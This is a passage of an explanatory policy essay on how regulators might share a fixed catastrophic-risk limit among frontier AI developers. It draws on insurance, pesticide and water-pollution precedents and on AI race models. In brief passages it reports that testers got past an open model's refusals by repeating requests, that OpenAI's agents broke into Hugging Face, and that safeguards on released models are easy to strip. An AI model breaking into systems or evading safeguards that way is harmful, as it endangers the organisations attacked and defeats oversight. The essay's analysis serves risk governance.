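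The main difficulty is that a catastrophe can cost far more than insurance covers. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), companies that combine several policies have at most $20 billion of total cover. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. An insurer that can owe at most $20 billion has no reason to charge for damage beyond that.

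Trout and colleagues suggest several ways to find more money. Developers could form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that they own together, as nuclear companies have done. Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds pay for only about 0.5% of cyber insurance, partly because they are expensive. (Trout, the corresponding author, works for a company that insures AI.)

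A bond's price might also reflect how likely investors think a catastrophe is, but Trout and colleagues doubt that it could replace a technical assessment, because investors know much less than the developers do. The price would not help in estimating the risk of extinction. Investors would not survive to bear the loss, so that risk needn't affect what they pay for the bond.

### Making competitors share the bill

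A company that can't pay for all the damage it causes is "judgment-proof". Its losses stop when it runs out of money, so it has too little reason to prevent damage beyond that point. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay in full, all the others pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is. He bases this on US state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies cover the obligations of an insurer that fails.

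Suppose each of twelve developers has a 1-in-12,000 chance per year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and can pay at most $100 billion. If each is liable only for the damage it causes, its expected bill is about $8 million a year, while the harm it can expect to cause is about $83 million a year. If the other eleven had to cover the remaining $900 billion, they would pay about $82 billion each. Each developer's expected bill would then rise to $83 million a year, of which $75 million would be for catastrophes that its competitors caused.

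Suppose one developer halves its risk, which prevents about $42 million of expected harm a year. If the formula for dividing the bill were based on each developer's actual risk, that developer's share of the bill for its competitors' catastrophes would also fall by nearly half. It would save about $40 million, nearly as much as the harm it prevents. But Friedman suggests estimating risk from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue. A better safeguard changes none of these, so the developer would save only $4 million, the same as without the scheme.

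The rest of the incentive would have to come from competitors. Each of them would save money if the developer became safer, so they might insist on audits, share safety tools, or charge careless members more in a mutual. Friedman sees this pressure as one of the scheme's main benefits, since companies understand each other's technology better than regulators do. He suggests an exemption from competition law so that they can agree on such measures. But companies that monitored one another might also agree to be lenient, or use safety rules to exclude a smaller rival.

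Another worry is that a company will take more risks if others help pay for the damage it causes. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the company spend all its own money before the others contribute. He admits that this could bankrupt a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, so he also considers having the others contribute above a fixed threshold, with the company repaying them over time. He argues that the present system has the same problem, except that victims, rather than other AI companies, cover whatever the company doesn't pay.

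Nuclear power has a version of this arrangement. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, as Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes after that. Even twelve AI companies with $100 billion each could pay only 7.5% of a $16 trillion disaster. Victims would also have to win in court first, and Friedman concedes his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

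None of these payments caps the total risk. A developer expecting billions in profit could pay $83 million a year and carry on, and so could any number of new developers. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that, when regulators are unsure what reductions will cost, fixing the quantity works better than setting a price if harm climbs steeply beyond some level. Expected deaths rise only in proportion to the probability of a catastrophe, so his argument gives little reason to prefer a cap for accidents that society can survive and compensate. The case for a cap is much stronger for harms that nobody could repay. Shared liability could still operate alongside a cap, giving companies already within the limit a reason to reduce their risk further.

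### Who could legitimately choose the number

In the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan contrast this with AI, where companies mostly govern themselves. The governments at Seoul had intended to define their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A year after that summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

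Existing limits on risk vary too widely for regulators to simply copy one. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Regulators can instead look at the risks people accept in daily life, or compare costs and benefits. Maritime regulators compared costs and benefits, using aviation companies' revenue to work out how much benefit should justify one death. Revenue would be a poor guide for AI because it may leave out benefits such as scientific discoveries.

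The choice therefore depends on values as well as evidence, and an elected legislature has the best claim to make it. Raman and colleagues recommend deliberation among many interested groups. Developers should take part because they know the technology and the cost of safeguards, but they shouldn't have the final say, since they would profit from a higher limit. A technical agency could then estimate the total risk and divide the limit among developers. Because the agency wouldn't set the limit itself, it would be harder to raise the limit quietly whenever the estimates came out too high.

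A single country can't legitimately decide how much risk the rest of the world should bear. If three governments each allowed their own developers a total risk of 1 in 1,000, the world would face about 3 in 1,000, because the risks would add up across countries just as they do across companies. Nuclear power offers only a partial model. Behrens and Özcan explain that many International Atomic Energy Agency standards are not binding, and that national regulators choose their own thresholds. France's benchmark for core damage is ten times stricter than the American one. An AI agreement would need to set the worldwide total first and then divide it among countries, which would probably be harder than dividing it among companies.

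### What to do when the total is too high

The total can exceed the limit when one developer goes over its share, or even when none does. In the first case, suppose one of twelve developers has a risk of 283 in a million instead of 83, which raises the total from 1,000 to 1,200. Cutting everyone's risk by a sixth would restore the limit, but it would leave the eleven compliant developers with 69 each and the violator with 236. The violator should make the whole reduction itself, and the regulator should be able to stop its training runs or releases until it does. A fine of $1 million, the maximum under California's SB 53, would hardly matter to a large frontier developer.

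The second case could arise if researchers found that people could combine several approved models to do something that none could do alone. The added risk might not belong to any one developer, so the regulator would have to reduce everyone's share or restrict the models involved. It could prepare for this by holding back part of the limit, in line with Raman and colleagues' advice to allow a margin of safety. Holding back a fifth would reduce each equal share from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 15,000.

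Because the estimates are so uncertain, a regulator shouldn't treat every small excess as an emergency. In radiation protection, exceeding a dose constraint prompts an investigation, while exceeding the dose limit is a breach. Koessler and colleagues suggest similar steps for AI. Crossing a threshold could trigger deeper testing, perhaps by outsiders, or require a developer to notify the regulator, which might have the power to veto the decision. SaferAI's stricter framework would pause development whenever a developer couldn't achieve the safeguards needed to stay within its risk tolerance.

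A sensible combination would be to investigate when the estimated total reaches, say, 80% of the limit, and to stop new releases at 100%. If the total exceeded the limit, developers would have to reduce the risk from models already in use. They could restrict access to a model on their own servers, or switch it off, within hours, but they could not do this for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

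## New entrants and open-weight releases under a fixed limit

A collective limit has to cope with developers that don't exist yet. Suppose that four more companies begin training frontier models when twelve developers already have equal shares, 1 in 12,000 each, of a yearly limit of 1 in 1,000. If the regulator keeps the limit and divides it again, each of the sixteen gets 1 in 16,000. If it leaves the old shares alone and gives each newcomer the same, the total rises to 1 in 750. (All the figures for AI risk in these examples are invented.)

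### Who pays for a newcomer

If the total rises, the public bears a third more risk. To keep the total fixed, the regulator has to decide who in the industry bears the burden.

When shares shrink, every existing developer has to cut its risk by a quarter, although it has done nothing differently. A model that was within its limit in December could be over it in January. The regulator might give existing developers a year to adjust, but if each newcomer immediately takes on its 1 in 16,000 risk, the total risk for that year is 1 in 800.

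If existing developers keep their shares of the limit, newcomers get nothing. The newcomers and their would-be customers lose out, while the developers who arrived first benefit. Even a newcomer with a model ten times safer than the others would have to stay out while the existing developers carried on.

The regulator could instead make newcomers buy their shares from the existing developers. At a price of $1 million for each one-in-a-million risk, each of the four would pay $62.5 million for a share of 1 in 16,000. If the existing developers got their shares for free, they would be selling something the public gave them.

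A reserve holds back part of the total limit for new entrants, so each existing developer has to work to a stricter limit from the start, even if no new companies arrive. If twelve developers are each allowed a risk of 1 in 15,000 and a fifth of the total limit is held back, the reserve has room for three newcomers with the same allowance but not for a fourth.

### Water-pollution budgets

American regulators face a similar problem when a new factory wants to discharge waste into a polluted river. Under the Clean Water Act, they limit how much of a pollutant the water can receive while still meeting its quality standards. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Permit Limits-Permitting to Meet a Total Maximum Daily Load (TMDL)*, the limit is generally the sum of allocations for "point sources", such as factory pipes, and "nonpoint sources", such as runoff from farmland, plus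 a margin of safety and sometimes a reserve. An older definition from the Wisconsin Legislature describes the reserve as the part of the load kept for new or expanding point sources.

Suppose a river can take 1,000 kilograms of a pollutant a day, and the budget allots 500 to pipes, 300 to runoff, 100 to the margin of safety and 100 to the reserve. A new factory that needs 60 can get it from the reserve. If a second factory then needs 60, only 40 remain, so it has to clean its waste further or get another polluter to discharge less. Taking the missing 20 from the margin of safety would defeat its purpose, which is to allow for errors in the estimates. An AI regulator would similarly need to keep its allowance for newcomers separate from its allowance for error.

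Officials write each point source's allocation into its permit as a limit, usually on total mass per day. A limit on concentration alone would let a factory comply by adding clean water instead of removing the pollutant. A limit on AI risk per user has the same weakness, since a developer could double its users, and its total risk, without exceeding the limit.

EPA doesn't exempt small sources either. Even if a budget treats a source as insignificant, its permit must contain a limit, which officials can set at the source's current discharge. They typically also require the source to monitor what it discharges. This would be a sensible way to treat small AI developers, because an exemption would let each of them grow without anybody recalculating the total.

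Congress meant states and EPA to begin setting the budgets in the 1970s, but they did so late. Boyd, of the research institute Resources for the Future, calls the provision "long-neglected" and says EPA turned to it partly because of the many lawsuits. Runoff is also much harder to measure than the flow from a pipe, and the figure for it can be little more than a rough allotment. If the true runoff in the example were 450 kilograms instead of 300, the river could exceed its limit even though every factory kept to its permit.

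Existing sources can use up a budget even if no new ones enter. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Wastewater Projection for 2025* reports that pollution from sewage plants had been falling as they upgraded their treatment. Planners expected the decline to stop once most of the large plants had finished upgrading, and population growth to become the main influence. An AI regulator might see the same pattern if developers adopted the cheap safeguards first and then kept adding users.

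### The pesticide risk cup

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 made EPA add up a person's exposure to each pesticide from food, drinking water and use around the home. EPA also had to consider the combined effect of different pesticides that harm the body in the same way. Competing manufacturers could therefore have to share one limit, much as AI developers would.

EPA's *Agency Actions under the Requirements of the Food Quality Protection Act* (1997) compared this limit to a cup. For long-term illnesses other than cancer, a full cup is the dose a person could receive every day for seventy years without significant risk. Each use of the pesticide adds to the cup, and once it is full, EPA can't approve another use until the level falls. A manufacturer can lower the level by reducing exposure or by supplying better data showing that the risk is smaller than EPA assumed. When EPA lacked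 data on exposures outside food, such as drinking water and lawn treatments, it generally set aside 5 to 20% of the cup for them. EPA could later replace this reserve with a measured figure, but the reserve wasn't meant to leave room for new products.

Better data can also reduce the exposure that a regulator considers acceptable. *An Agreement Between EPA and Pesticide Manufacturers* (Bueschen, 2001) describes how this happened with chlorpyrifos, then the most common pesticide in and around American homes. EPA's preliminary assessment used an extra threefold safety factor for children and found the risk from food acceptable. New data then showed that newborn rats were more sensitive than adults, so EPA raised the factor to ten. This put the short-term risk from food above the acceptable level, even though use of the pesticide had not increased.

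Chlorpyrifos is an organophosphate, one of a family of insecticides that attack the nervous system. Deciding which uses of these insecticides could stay within a shared limit proved very contentious. In February 1998, EPA staff appeared to favour proposing to revoke the permitted residue levels for all organophosphates and then working out which could stay. Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues (1998), in *The Food Quality Protection Act*, report a "storm of protest" from manufacturers, farmers and the food industry. One of the four was the general counsel of a pesticide trade association. Vice President Gore told the agency to work with the Department of Agriculture, and EPA set up an advisory committee.

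The committee discussed criteria such as toxicity and importance to farming but, according to EPA's *Decision-Making Criteria* (1998), recommended neither a method for applying them nor a weight for each. Swinton, Batie and Schulz (1999), in *FQPA Implementation to Reduce Pesticide Residue Risks*, noted that most of the scientific debate had been about the size of the cup and very little about who should get the space in it. Someone has to choose, for example, between golf courses and strawberry growers if both need the same restricted pesticide.

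EPA's early restrictions targeted the most worrying products and uses one at a time. In 1999 it restricted two of the most toxic organophosphates. One was critical for apple growers, who could keep using it but had to cut the maximum from twelve pounds an acre to nine (NASD, *Organophosphates and the Risk Cup*, 1999). In June 2000, after eight days of formal negotiations, EPA reached an agreement on chlorpyrifos with the basic manufacturers. It had also begun drafting a notice to cancel the riskiest uses. The manufacturers gave up nearly all home uses and use on tomatoes but kept most uses on other crops.

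New products still reached the market under the new law. *New Approaches to Minor Uses* reports that EPA and its partners registered 814 new minor uses in 1999 and 901 in 2000, over 80% of them for reduced-risk pesticides. Many of these presumably didn't count toward the organophosphates' shared risk limit, because they worked differently. If a single limit covered every kind of catastrophe, AI developers couldn't avoid it this way. But a regulator could still make room for a safer newcomer by restricting the most dangerous existing models instead of cutting every developer's share equally.

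### How many developers would need a share

There is no official count of frontier developers. The twelve in these examples are the companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed. The same study named eight others as having no framework. Including them would bring the total to twenty and cut each developer's equal share of the limit to 1 in 20,000.

A company whose models are dangerous needs a share of the limit even if it doesn't lead the field. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. The gap on Epoch AI's capability index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

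In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated 32-step network attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

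| Measurement | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| General ability, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has started to widen. The gap in general ability may also be larger than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI says it can't predict from its own results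 whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Developers a year behind the leaders would still matter under a fixed limit. If every developer whose models reach a given level of hacking ability needs a share of the limit, the number needing a share will keep rising as others reach that level, whether or not anyone new joins the leaders.

### A yearly flow and a lasting stock

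A yearly allowance suits a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the model adds risk only while people can use it. If the developer withdraws the model, the part of the allowance it used becomes free for the next model or for a newcomer.

An open-weight release adds to the stock of models in circulation. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. People can remove the safeguards that remain, which may be weak to begin with. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

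The risk from one release can change over the years. It grows if people give the model better software tools, train it further or, as Jones and colleagues warned, combine it with newer models. It falls if defenders fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit.

Suppose a developer releases one model a year and each model starts with a risk of 10 in a million a year. The table shows the yearly risk from all the developer's models still in use. The developer's share of the collective limit is 83 in a million (1 in 12,000).

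| Type of release (risk in a million per year) | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with each model replacing the last | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Open, and each model's risk halves every year | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Open, and each model's risk stays the same | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Open, and each model's risk grows by 20% a year | 10 | 74 | 260 |

If each model's risk stays the same, the developer exceeds its share in the ninth year. If it grows by 20% a year, the developer does so in the sixth. Stopping new releases then doesn't bring the developer back within its share, because the old models remain available. But if each model's risk halves every year, the total never goes above 20. In general, if each release starts at a risk of *r* and loses a fraction *d* of its remaining risk every year, the total levels off at *r/d*. Whether open releases can fit under a fixed limit therefore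 depends heavily on how fast defences reduce the risk from released models, which nobody knows.

A cautious regulator could count each open release against its developer's allowance until there was good evidence that the release's risk had fallen. If that risk stayed constant, the developer in the example could make only eight releases. This rule resembles the risk cup, except that a pesticide manufacturer can make room by giving up a use. Critics of the chlorpyrifos agreement complained that it left cancelled products on the shelves, but shops eventually sell their remaining stock, while a downloaded model can be used and copied indefinitely.

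A developer may also go out of business while its open models are still in use. Suppose this happens to one of the twelve after its open releases have used up its whole share. If another company takes its place, the twelve active developers have to divide 917 in a million instead of 1,000. Each gets 76 in a million, a smaller share because of releases it did not make.

### Whose share pays for a modified copy

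People can change an open-weight model and publish the result. Suppose a model has a risk of 2 in a million a year with its safeguards and 10 in a million without them. If the regulator counts only the 2, its total will be too low as soon as somebody publishes a copy without safeguards. Since removing safeguards is often easy, it would be better to attribute all 10 to the original developer from the start.

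It is harder to say whose share of the limit should cover a danger that someone other than the original developer adds. Suppose a small company trains the model further on data about viruses and raises the model's risk from 10 to 25. The company caused the extra 15, so its own share should cover it, if it has one. But the person who modifies a model may be anonymous or have no money. The extra risk would then count against the original developer's share, or against a common reserve, which would leave less for all the other developers.

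The original developer has the weaker claim to an exemption, because it could have kept the model on its own servers. But counting the risk from every later use against the developer could make open release impossible for anyone, including university groups whose models are nearly harmless. It would be reasonable to count the risk from changes that were inexpensive and foreseeable at release, and leave the rest to the reserve.

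Whichever rule it chose, the regulator shouldn't charge for each copy separately. A thousand copies without safeguards are mostly substitutes for one another.

The chlorpyrifos agreement reached companies that hadn't signed it. More than 800 products contained the chemical, so EPA negotiated only with the makers of the nearly pure ingredient and their affiliates. These makers agreed to add label conditions requiring anyone who used the ingredient in another product to drop the banned uses too. Bueschen says the restrictions would "trickle down" to hundreds of products from other companies.

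An AI developer could write similar conditions into the licence for an open-weight model. They would bind respectable companies but have much less force against anybody else. A pesticide company has to keep buying the ingredient, so the supplier can enforce its conditions by refusing to sell, whereas somebody who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from the developer.

### Developers outside the regulator's reach

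Both open-weight models that AISI tested came from Chinese companies, so a limit set in London or Washington would not bind their developers. Governments can also choose to leave open models out of their rules. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed models reportedly did not yet cover open ones.

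Suppose twelve domestic developers share a risk limit of 1 in 1,000, and four foreign developers each impose a risk of 1 in 12,000. If the regulator ignores the foreign developers, it counts a total risk of 1 in 1,000 while the public faces 1 in 750. If it subtracts the foreign risk before dividing the limit, each domestic developer gets only 1 in 18,000. That is stricter than the 1 in 16,000 each would get if the foreign developers accepted equal shares.

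Subtracting foreign risk from the domestic allowance keeps the total accurate, but it restricts careful developers because others are careless, and it can't go on for long. If the foreign risk reached 1 in 1,000, domestic developers would have no allowance left, and the public would still be at the limit even if those developers all shut down. A developer could also move abroad and release its model from there, which would put people in the country it left in the same danger.

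The regulator would still have some influence over foreign models. If a foreign developer hosts its own model, the regulator could make access to the domestic market depend on meeting the limit. For open-weight models, it could forbid domestic cloud companies from hosting dangerous ones, which would discourage ordinary businesses from using them but wouldn't affect a criminal with a private copy. Only an agreement with the other government would deal with the source of the risk from open-weight models.

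### Whether open release could lower the total

The analysis above counts an open-weight release as an addition to the total risk. Supporters of open-weight releases argue that they can reduce the total, because the people who protect computer systems can use the models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

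Low prices help attackers as well. Papadatos, of SaferAI, called Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A report that Epoch AI published on October 29, 2026 gives some support for this. For six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

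In principle, a regulator could count both the misuse and the defensive benefit of an open release in the same total. Suppose other models impose a risk of 1,000 in a million a year, and an open release would add 10 in a million through misuse. If the release helped defenders prevent more than 1% of the other risk, the total would fall. But the defensive benefit might end when a better tool appeared, while copies of the model would remain. The result is also likely to differ by type of harm. The argument from defence is weaker for biological weapons because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing software, which a company can do in days.

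Openness also allows more scrutiny. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to a model's parameters. If outside researchers found a flaw in a training method that all twelve developers used, the discovery could reduce the risk from all of them at once. This is a good reason to give researchers access, but a developer can do that without releasing the model publicly.

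The remaining argument is that if a few companies control the most capable models, they or their governments could use them to dominate everyone else or cut people off. Users of an open model have a copy that no provider can change or withdraw. A collective limit could concentrate control further, particularly if it protected existing developers' shares. A regulator that counted only accidents and misuse by outsiders would miss this danger. Still, publishing a model's parameters doesn't give everyone the hardware to run it at scale, so the largest companies and governments would keep much of their advantage.

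These benefits would make a ban on all open releases hard to justify. But releasing a model with dangerous abilities can't be undone, whereas delaying it by mistake would only lose some months of benefits. Developers could first give the model to defenders and researchers, and publish it only once the weaknesses it can exploit had been fixed. The delay helps only until someone else publishes an equivalent model, which by AISI's estimate may take just four to seven months.

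## How one developer's release changes the risk from others

Dividing a limit on total risk among developers is simplest when each developer's risk depends only on its own actions, but competition makes that doubtful. A release can change how long a rival tests its next model, which safeguards the rival keeps, and how quickly it can build the model after that. One release could therefore make a regulator's risk measurements for every developer out of date within a month.

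### How a release can raise or lower a rival's risk

When one developer releases a better model, its competitors lose customers until they match it, so they have a reason to finish testing sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also take time and money away from research on keeping AI under control and make it harder for the racers to cooperate on that research.

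Competitors may also lower their safeguards, which several frameworks allow when another developer's model has weaker protection. The same work suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

A release also shows competitors that something is possible, and researchers may publish how it works or take what they know to their next employer. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, or a thief steals them, a careless company can offer a model it couldn't have built alone.

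Models also help build their successors. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If engineers at other companies use a released model in a similar way, the release speeds up their next models too.

Some effects lower the risk. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), expects defenders to need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, though he warns against treating this as an excuse for recklessness. Developers can copy one another's safety methods. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). Developers can also learn from one another's accidents. For example, any developer could read how OpenAI's agents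 broke into Hugging Face and check its own test environments.

Developers may offset part of these gains by going faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs with illustrative numbers. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66%.

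### Why three risks of 0.10% can make 0.42%

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three developers would have a 0.10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe if it were the only developer, and that each rival's release adds a net 0.02 percentage points to that chance. With two rivals, each developer's risk is 0.14%. The total is then 0.42%, compared with 0.30% if the releases had no effect on rivals' risk.

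If *n* developers each have a risk *a* alone, and each release adds *b* to every rival's risk, then:

total = *na* + *n*(*n* − 1)*b*

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of developers, because each developer affects every other.

| Developers | Sum of the risks each would have alone | Added through rivals | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30% | 0.12% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 0.40% | 0.24% | 0.64% |
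| 5 | 0.50% | 0.40% | 0.90% |
| 12 | 1.20% | 2.64% | 3.84% |

The formula probably overstates the risk when there are many developers, since a developer that has already cut its testing to a week can't cut it much further. *b* could also be negative. If each release lowered every rival's risk by 0.01 percentage points, the total for three developers would be 0.24%.

Fixed shares fail here even if every developer is honest. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.30% and allots a third of it to each of three developers. It assesses them one at a time, finds that each would pose a 0.10% risk if it alone released its model, and approves all three. Once all three have released their models, each poses a 0.14% risk and has exceeded its share without changing its own model.

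To bring the total back to 0.30%, each developer would have to cut the risk it would pose on its own to 0.06%. With a fourth developer, the figure would be 0.015%. With five, the effects on rivals alone would total 0.40%, so the developers could not meet the limit without also reducing those effects.

### Charging a release for the risk it causes elsewhere

A regulator could hold a developer responsible for any increase its release causes in the risk from competitors. Suppose developer A's release adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk from B and to the risk from C, while their releases don't affect the risk from anyone else. The risk is then 0.10% from A and 0.15% each from B and C. If the regulator holds each developer responsible for the risk from its own models, B and C are responsible for the increase A caused. If it attributes risk to the release that caused it, A is responsible for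 0.20% and B and C for 0.10% each. The total is 0.40% under both methods, but only the second gives A a reason to consider its effect on the others.

Charging each developer for the difference its withdrawal would make seems equally natural but collects too much. In the original example, withdrawing one of the three developers lowers the total from 0.42% to 0.24%, a difference of 0.18 points. Three such charges add up to 0.54%, because they count each effect between two developers twice. Charging for the increase at the time of release gives the right total, but the three developers pay 0.10%, 0.14% and 0.18% simply because of the order in which they arrived. Averaging over all possible orders gives 0.14% each. (Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.)

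The arithmetic doesn't determine who is to blame. If B shortens its tests after A's release, that is B's decision, and attributing all of the added risk to A would let B save money on testing while A was blamed for the result. It would be sensible to attribute to B the risk from cutting its own tests or safeguards, and to A the risk that B couldn't prevent, such as the risk from A's model parameters spreading to people who remove the model's safeguards.

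Labs could also be charged money for the risk they create. In Gan's model, each of the three labs counts only a third of the catastrophic risk that its research creates for the group. A charge that made each lab count all of it would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 33%. A common limit on the computing power labs spend on making models more capable would lower it to 6%. The charge achieves less because the labs still compete for customers. It also covers only the labs' own losses, so a charge that included harm to the public would have to be higher.

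In practice, nobody can measure an effect of 0.02 percentage points. A regulator could begin with records of how long each company planned to test a model, how long it actually tested it, and whether a rival made an announcement in the meantime. Companies might do some of this checking themselves through a mutual insurer, as one expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues suggested.

### The race in "Racing to the Precipice"

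Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much safety competitors would give up in a race. The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety affects the outcome. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

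A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
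2. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because either AI succeeds with probability *s*.
3. Lower safety also makes a disaster likelier if the team would have won anyway. With *n* equally matched teams, that costs ε/*n*.
4. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill matters more relative to risk-taking. The table applies the paper's formulas to an example with μ = 2.

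| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

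Adding teams can lower the risk of a disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to be the most capable of five than of two. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. The race they describe ends with one winner, which matches the fear that whoever first builds superintelligence will decide everyone's future, but it less accurately describes companies that release models several times a year and can each cause an accident.

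### Why Polborn's competitors choose the same restrictions

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, starts with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would reportedly have stopped if the chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million. Polborn calls the idea that anyone could calculate that limit so exactly "pure fantasy".

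In his model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of beating the others. But if any player goes past a hidden threshold, a catastrophe destroys them all. The chance of a catastrophe therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

If A's restrictions are tighter than B's, they don't protect anyone, because the danger depends only on B's. A can loosen its restrictions to B's level and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk. Every player stricter than the loosest has the same reason to relax, so in any stable outcome all players choose the same restrictions. How strict these can be depends on the player who most wants to win, because that player would be the first to loosen them. It is also always stable for every player to drop all restrictions.

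The result can be very dangerous even if everyone fears a catastrophe much more than they want to win. Suppose each player considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of a catastrophe in the safest stable outcome depends on how much a small technical advantage improves a player's chance of winning:

| | 2 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|
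| A small advantage helps moderately | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| A small advantage helps greatly | 42% | 19% |

The worst case is two rival developers, because with more of them, slightly loosening safety standards is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer.

These results depend on the assumption of a single hidden threshold. That assumption may be a fair approximation if twelve developers share the same flawed training method. But if each can have its own accident, A's tighter restrictions do reduce the total risk, and an extra developer adds a danger that Polborn's model leaves out. The table therefore doesn't show that a regulator should welcome more developers.

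### Why other models reach different results

Gan assumes that every lab adds to the total risk. In his model, labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists has the best chance of a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at one lab ruins them all. Gan takes the 75% risk for three racing labs as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model gives a risk of 53% with two labs and 81% with four. These figures assume that the risk each lab adds at a given speed shrinks as the number of labs grows. If that risk stays the same, each lab may slow down when others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

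Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The outcome depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose, with invented numbers and a constant yearly risk while the leader is ahead of safety, that a firm's profits would grow by:

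- 10% a year if it raced while its rival stood still
- 4% a year if both raced
- 2% a year if both kept pace with safety research.

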